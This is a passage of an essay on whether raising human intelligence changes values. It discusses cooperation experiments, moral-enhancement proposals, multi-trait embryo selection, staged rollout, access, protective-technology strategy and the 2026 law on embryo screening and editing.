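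There was also no lasting gap in a stag hunt, where neither player gains by abandoning a cooperative partner. So intelligence made the most difference when players had to give up a small immediate gain for a larger one later. Arms control between long-term rivals involves a similar choice if each can see what the other is doing, but a secret weapon that could win a war in a day does not.

The main result has held up fairly well. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found a similar gap among 214 people in Heidelberg. Garett Jones had earlier compared experiments at different universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. However, universities differ in many other ways.

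### Mixed groups

Enhanced people would live among everyone else for decades, so experiments that mix people of different abilities are more relevant than those that separate them. In Heidelberg, lower-scoring players cooperated about 22 percentage points more in mixed groups than among themselves during the first half of a session. They also earned more, and the mixed groups earned more overall, but higher-scoring players did slightly worse than they would have among themselves.

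This is evidence against the fear that clever players would simply exploit the others. But in mixed groups, the clever players did become less likely to forgive a partner who had defected. The researchers attribute this to the lower payoff from forgiveness when partners make more mistakes.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a game where two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they preferred after disclosure. Enhancement might be hard to keep secret, and people who know they are enhanced may treat others the same way.

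Studies of trust suggest that intelligence is linked more to reciprocity than to altruism. In 2009 Stephen Burks and colleagues studied about a thousand trainee truck drivers in the United States. Those who scored higher on cognitive tests were more patient and sent more money to a stranger who could choose whether to return any. When the roles were reversed, they gave more to people who had sent them money and less to people who hadn't. Reciprocity is good among equals, but it gives little protection to people who have nothing to offer in return.

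### From laboratory games to catastrophes

The stakes in these games were tiny. In Heidelberg each point was worth €0.004, so a player who betrayed a cooperative partner gained less than one cent and cost the partner about 14 cents. People may behave quite differently when they could gain control of a country or lose their lives.

The players also had plenty of practice. A Heidelberg session could last for 151 rounds, and more intelligent players gained an advantage only as they learned from the results. Intelligence had no significant effect on players' opening moves. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles cannot practice with real ones, so the opening move may be the better comparison.

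Personality did affect initial cooperation. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, the more agreeable group started out cooperating about 10 percentage points more often, although the difference later faded. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because their more cautious members feared betrayal. If these results carried over to a crisis that happens only once, a leader's character might matter more than intelligence. This extrapolates a long way from students playing for small sums, but no further than the claim, based on the same experiments, that smarter leaders would keep the peace.

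The players in these games also could not invent anything. They chose between two options the experimenters gave them, so the experiments leave out the main way Persson and Savulescu expect intelligence to cause harm.

Finally, the games measured average behaviour between pairs of people. Most pairs do well if 90 per cent of players cooperate, but the same rate would be disastrous with a weapon that one person can use against millions.

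## Proposals for raising capability while keeping values

Laboratory games suggest that more intelligent people miss fewer chances to cooperate, but one person who doesn't want to cooperate may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu therefore propose improving people's motives as well as their abilities. Other writers propose selecting embryos for kindness as well as intelligence, proceeding in small steps, giving everyone access, or developing protective tools first. Nobody has tried any of these proposals as part of a programme to raise human intelligence, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

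### Moral enhancement

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral instincts suit small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They don't feel a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one, and they feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. These instincts are a poor guide to handling climate change or nuclear weapons. Because voters share them, democratic governments struggle to act for distant or future people.

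John Danaher explains on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions that the philosophers Persson and Savulescu don't think better technology and political institutions will be enough. They think people may also have to become less self-centred and more impartial. They expect moral education to help, but they also want research into drugs and genetic changes that could strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

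Some proposals would deliberately change people's values to stop new capabilities from leading them into disaster. This would probably work better against greed than against fear. Two states that no longer want to dominate each other may still arm if each doubts the other, since a government can't measure the kindness of a rival's president the way it can count missiles.

No existing treatment does what supporters of these proposals hope. Volunteers who took citalopram wanted more money to give a stranger an electric shock, but a year on a similar drug didn't reduce violent convictions among impulsive offenders in Australia.

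The philosopher Thomas Douglas made a narrower case in his 2008 paper *Moral Enhancement*. He considered emotions that interfere with almost any motive people would call good, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse towards violence. Suppose a man feels uneasy around colleagues of another race and is ashamed of it. Douglas argued that such a man may take a drug to weaken the feeling, if a safe one exists and he chooses it himself. The drug would bring him closer to values he already holds, so this would not be value drift.

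John Harris objected that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. He wanted people to remain "free to fall", a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, because he saw no virtue in doing what one can't avoid. Persson and Savulescu replied that a woman who is kind by temperament is as free as a cruel one, because she could steal from her neighbour but sees good reasons not to. The shock experiment supports them, since volunteers on citalopram asked for more money to give shocks but could still choose to give them. Douglas's ashamed man might even feel freer without an impulse he never wanted.

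Harris's objection is stronger against a treatment that would make some acts impossible. Persson and Savulescu imagined one, the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anybody about to commit murder. They accepted that it would reduce freedom but thought that preventing terrible crimes could justify this.

Harris would rather improve people's reasoning. tsvibt likewise thinks that values depend on understanding, and that better values often come from unusually insightful people. Better reasoning would help someone who wants to do right but is confused about how, though it would do much less to stop someone who understands exactly what a weapon will do and wants that result.

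Such people are also the least likely to volunteer for treatment. Suppose a drug removed any wish to commit mass murder, and 90 per cent of the public took it but only 10 per cent of would-be mass murderers did. The number of would-be mass murderers would fall by just a tenth. Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008 and suggested that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education. Douglas's defence doesn't cover obligatory enhancement, because it relies on the person's own choice.

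Compulsion also makes it urgent to decide whose morality to use. Persson and Savulescu chose altruism and a sense of justice because most moral traditions value both, but people disagree about what these require. They discussed oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and babies. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders, although many oxytocin findings have been hard to replicate. A nationalist government might consider such favouritism a moral improvement. The officials in charge would also be ordinary people, with the same short-sightedness the treatment is meant to cure.

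Voluntary treatment for impulses that people already regret is easy to defend, but it would leave most of the danger in place. A compulsory programme might reduce the danger more, but only if the government running it could be trusted to define goodness for everyone else.

### Selecting for several traits

Parents could try to influence a child's character by choosing embryos on several polygenic scores at once, for example favoring high intelligence and low callousness. This would change the mix of values in the next generation without changing the values of anyone already alive.

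Adding traits reduces the gain on each one. Suppose a clinic gives equal weight to k scores that are unrelated to one another and picks the embryo with the highest total. An embryo that leads on the total is usually fairly good on several scores and rarely the best on any of them. The gain on each trait is:

gain on each trait = gain from selecting for that trait alone / √k

With ten embryos and a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, the expected gains are:

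| Traits selected | Gain in IQ |
|---|---|
| Intelligence only | 5.7 points |
| Intelligence and 1 other | 4.0 |
| Intelligence and 3 others | 2.8 |
| Intelligence and 8 others | 1.9 |

Parents who care about several traits gain more in total by selecting for all of them than for only one. With four traits, each gains half as much as it would alone, so the combined gain is twice that from selecting for a single trait. The gain in each trait shrinks less when the scores for the desired traits are positively correlated. If the scores for high intelligence and low callousness correlated at 0.4, selecting for both would still raise IQ by about 4.7 points.

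Nobody has a good polygenic score for callousness. The closest trait with a large genetic study is antisocial behaviour, and common variants explain only about 8 per cent of its variance. Even selecting on a perfect score for those variants, with equal weight given to intelligence, would reduce antisocial behaviour by about 0.22 SD. If 2.3 per cent of unselected children were above some dangerous level, about 1.3 per cent of selected children would be. This reduction would be worthwhile, but real scores capture far less of the variance than a perfect one would.

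Callousness seems to be partly genetic. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied English twins whose teachers had rated them at age seven, and attributed about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. But teachers have to guess at motives from behaviour, so they may rate a noisy child as callous and miss a charming one who manipulates his friends. Selecting on a score built from their ratings would partly favour children who are easy to teach.

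Selecting for agreeable children could also make atrocities easier to organise. In 2015 Laurent Bègue and colleagues published a study of 66 people who had taken part in a television game show version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. The more agreeable and conscientious people had been willing to give a stranger stronger electric shocks when the host told them to. The sample was small, but it's a good reason not to assume that pleasant people are morally reliable, and a country also needs some people who are willing to offend their superiors.

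If every clinic used the same scores, society could lose many of these people without anyone intending it, and a state might cause the same loss deliberately. In *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, Darnovsky and Hosman (2017) warn that altering future children could begin a new era of eugenics, with new forms of inequality and discrimination.

A milder rule would preserve more variety. The clinic could exclude the two embryos out of ten with the highest callousness scores and let the parents choose freely among the rest. Parents choosing for IQ would give up only about half a point, because the best of eight is nearly as good as the best of ten. But even if the callousness score captured the full effect of common genetic variants, antisocial behaviour would fall by only about 0.06 SD. A rule mild enough to preserve variety would therefore do little to offset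 a large rise in capability.

### Small steps and long waits

One proposal is for researchers to raise intelligence a little, wait about twenty years to see how the children turn out, and only then go further. Observing the children carefully could reveal changes in values that nobody predicted, whichever traits parents select.

However, small steps are hard to learn from. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between enhanced children and a comparison group, researchers need roughly this many children in each group:

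children per group = 16/d²

Sixteen children in each group would be enough to detect a change of one standard deviation (SD) in callousness. Detecting a change of 0.1 SD would take about 1,600 per group, and detecting a change half that size would take four times as many. A cautious programme would therefore need to enrol thousands of families and follow them for decades, which no embryo-screening company has done.

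Delaying enhancement also carries a risk if enhanced people would make the world safer. Suppose the yearly risk of a global catastrophe is 0.5 per cent and enhanced adults would cut it to 0.25 per cent. Over twenty years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 90 per cent at the higher risk and 95 per cent at the lower one, so each twenty-year delay would reduce that chance by about five percentage points. Going ahead without delay would be worthwhile only if it added less risk than that, for example by producing a generation of dangerous people. Nobody knows how much risk either choice would add, and if enhanced people would make a catastrophe more likely, as Persson and Savulescu fear, waiting would be much safer.

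Companies and scientific societies disagree about how fast to go with gene editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, telling an audience that with good funding "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Three gene and cell therapy organisations estimated in 2025 that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

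One of those risks is mosaicism, in which an edit changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't confirm that the rest were edited as intended. By the time researchers finish a twenty-year study, some of the children studied may have children of their own, who could inherit the changes.

With reversible enhancements, researchers can compare a consenting adult with her earlier self within months, and she can stop if the results are bad. A permanent edit to an adult's liver or blood cells is less risky for other people than an edit to an embryo, because she is unlikely to pass it on to her children. But adult gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, and one man died in 2022 after an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment.

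However, methods for enhancing adults are weak. Stimulants barely improve healthy people's thinking, and many of the genetic variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is growing, before the person is old enough to consent. Trials in adults could still show which kinds of change tend to disturb people's motives, and researchers could rule those out before anyone tried them in embryos.

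None of this would prevent an arms race, because enhanced people who are as kind as before might still invent a new weapon.

### Access for everyone

Partly because of arms races and reckless inventors, tsvibt wants intelligence amplification to be widely available, so that the moral majority gains power along with the reckless few it has to restrain. He also worries that if only a few people had access, they might reject the majority's rules even if they had once accepted them.

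Who adopts the technology early matters a great deal. Suppose 1 per cent of people are reckless and are ten times as likely as others to seek enhancement while it is scarce. They would then make up about 9 per cent of the enhanced, falling back to 1 per cent if everyone used it.

tsvibt also hopes that wealth from extra intelligence would improve people's values. Prosperous societies can afford to care about strangers and the distant future, he argues, and can spend more on watching for dangerous research. He cites the long decline in war and the growth of welfare and liberty, while allowing that industrial wealth may only be one possible cause. The same wealth also paid for nuclear arsenals.

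Even with universal access, embryo methods would take decades to produce an enhanced majority of adults. If every American baby born from 2027 onwards were enhanced, most American adults would still be unenhanced until about 2075, because the median American adult is now about 48. tsvibt's argument therefore works better for a method that adults can use.

Screening embryos for every birth would also be expensive at current prices. One company, Orchid Health, charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, D'Agostino reports, and an IVF cycle starts at around $15,000, so one cycle with ten embryos screened would cost about $40,000. Doing this for all of the roughly 3.7 million babies born in the United States each year would cost nearly $150 billion. Prices would fall with mass use, but IVF would still be physically demanding for women who could have conceived without it.

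Even if enhancement were free, parents could have little choice about using it. If a university has 1,000 places and every applicant gains seven IQ points, the same 1,000 people get in. A child whose family refused would fall behind, so everyone would take part, including people who wished that nobody did. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many parents to use gene editing reluctantly. He imagines a mother who has suffered racial discrimination and can change her future child's skin colour. She might find the idea abhorrent and still feel that a responsible parent should do it. Her decision would spare her child some prejudice while making that prejudice seem more normal to everyone else.

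Competition over intelligence is less wasteful than competition over height, because other people also benefit when a surgeon or engineer thinks more clearly. A government could therefore pay for screening against disease, and perhaps for intelligence, but not for traits that mainly help one child at another's expense. This would reduce the pressure on parents without removing it.

Rival states are a harder problem. If one country enhanced all its children, its neighbours could reasonably fear its future scientists and start their own programmes, less cautiously if they started late. Sharing the method would ease some of that fear, as it does with vaccines, but it would also give every participating government more people able to design weapons.

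### Protective tools first

Differential technological development would deal with dangerous inventions by trying to control the order in which they arrive. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term, Bostrom gave the example of deploying defences against tiny self-copying machines before many independent groups could build them. The approach tries to keep new capability from leading to worse outcomes without changing people's values.

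With nuclear weapons, the capability came before the technical safeguards. In the early 1960s, more than fifteen years after Hiroshima, the United States began fitting its bombs with coded locks. Until then, preventing unauthorised use depended largely on guards and rules.

Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban a commercially valuable technology, and preferred to influence the order in which technologies are developed. Nielsen thinks he was too dismissive of bans. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have prevented or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban. Controlling scarce equipment can delay a technology too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing computer chips, and the United States has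 pressed it to limit sales to China. Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up with ASML.

It is often hard to tell which tools are protective. Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree about brain-computer interfaces, some calling them obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. An implant might help people keep up with advanced AI, or it might let a company or government control the people who use it. Bostrom later warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against global warming.

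Intelligence amplification is also hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended pursuing "intelligence augmentation, information technology, and surveillance" because they could reduce many kinds of risk, but Persson and Savulescu put cognitive enhancement among the things that increase risk. Bostrom's paper also recommended superintelligent AI, partly as a defence against dangerous nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it as protective. Whether people consider a technology protective seems to depend partly on which danger they are worried about at the time.

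Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide long-term funding. He thinks it is easier to judge whether existing tools, such as fire-resistant building materials, belong in it, and he wants independent groups to reassess each line of research regularly. He also points out that the approach shifts power towards people who build technology, because it assumes that problems caused by one technology should be solved with another.

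The approach is still useful where the direction is fairly clear. Better methods for measuring callousness or detecting a patient's unnoticed mania would make almost any enhancement safer, and it's hard to see how they would help someone build a weapon. But a state might misuse a test of character to choose obedient citizens, so even these tools would need limits.

Agar's case against radical enhancement offers a related approach, improving people's tools rather than the people themselves. As Danaher explains it, Agar separates the results of using an ability from the value of using it. A calculator gives a student the right answer, but she misses the satisfaction of understanding the problem. Agar fears that radical enhancement would deprive people of many such satisfactions. He compares society to a pharaoh who could build a pyramid by altering his workers' bodies or by buying machines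 to move the stones. The machines get the pyramid built with less risk to the workers.

Danaher replies that Agar counts the moral risks of enhancing people and leaves out those of not enhancing them. If Persson and Savulescu are right that ordinary people can't be trusted with modern weapons, better machines alone won't help. External tools can also change values, as ploughs and soap operas did. But people can usually replace a tool more easily than a genome, which is a good reason to try tools first when either would work.

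### The law in late 2026

In 2026 the law restricts genetic methods much more than tools, and editing more than selection. British clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in law, according to a committee paper from the fertility regulator, the HFEA (2026). They may test for a serious condition only if there is a particular risk of it, usually because the parents or their relatives are known carriers. Polygenic scoring fits none of the permitted purposes, so choosing an embryo by its score for intelligence or heart disease is unlawful.

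Some couples have found a way around this. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* describes patients who get embryo data from British clinics and have American companies score it through polygenic embryo testing (PGT-P). In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, the regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, insists that a clinician who acts on the results is breaking the law. But a couple can ask for a particular embryo without giving a reason, and Cristina Hickman, who founded a London fertility clinic, doubts that a judge would force a patient to accept a different one.

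The two sides also disagree about who may see the data. Thompson argues that patients have no automatic right to an embryo's full genetic sequence. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK* replies that genetic data linked to an identifiable patient are personal data, which patients can generally demand to see. It favours honest counselling over a complete ban.

American clinics can legally offer embryo scoring, though the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises against using it outside supervised research. Nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Every year for about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to a spending bill that stops the agency from considering trials of heritable changes to embryos.

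The clause lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it about two weeks later, according to Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) found it again in Section 734 of the 2027 spending bill, which the House passed in June. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the start-up Origin Genomics hopes to show that the benefits of editing out disease now outweigh the risks. Also in June, Columbia University researchers reported editing early embryos with much less damage to their chromosomes than before, though they don't consider the method ready for use in pregnancies.

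More than 40 countries prohibit heritable editing, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, but a company could look for a place with weaker rules. One start-up's co-founder has discussed running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and another start-up has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2026, two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called in the medical journal JAMA for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

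Most official arguments for these rules concern safety and accuracy. Thompson argues mainly that scoring doesn't work well and could lead couples to discard healthy embryos. A few rules forbid even safe and accurate uses. British clinics, for example, may not help parents choose a child's sex for social reasons. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which about 30 countries have ratified, would forbid even a perfectly safe genetic enhancement, because it allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never with the aim of altering descendants.

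These rules protect shared norms about how people should have children. They don't require anyone to check whether enhanced children grow up less kind, and Britain's rules would also block parents from selecting against callousness. The American clause treats an edit to raise intelligence the same as an edit to prevent a fatal disease.

Lawmakers may also know too little about what the public wants. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would otherwise have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A Dutch group that reviewed a decade of such studies concluded that researchers often ask people which uses they approve of without asking about the values behind those answers.

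Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist who works with the group, describes the problem of when to regulate as the Collingridge dilemma. Rules are easiest to make while a technology is new and its effects are poorly understood, and hardest to change once those effects are widely known. The delay is unusually long here because the first children whose parents used Nucleus's embryo service won't turn 18 until about 2044. A government that waits to see what kind of adults they become will be regulating an industry about 25 years old.
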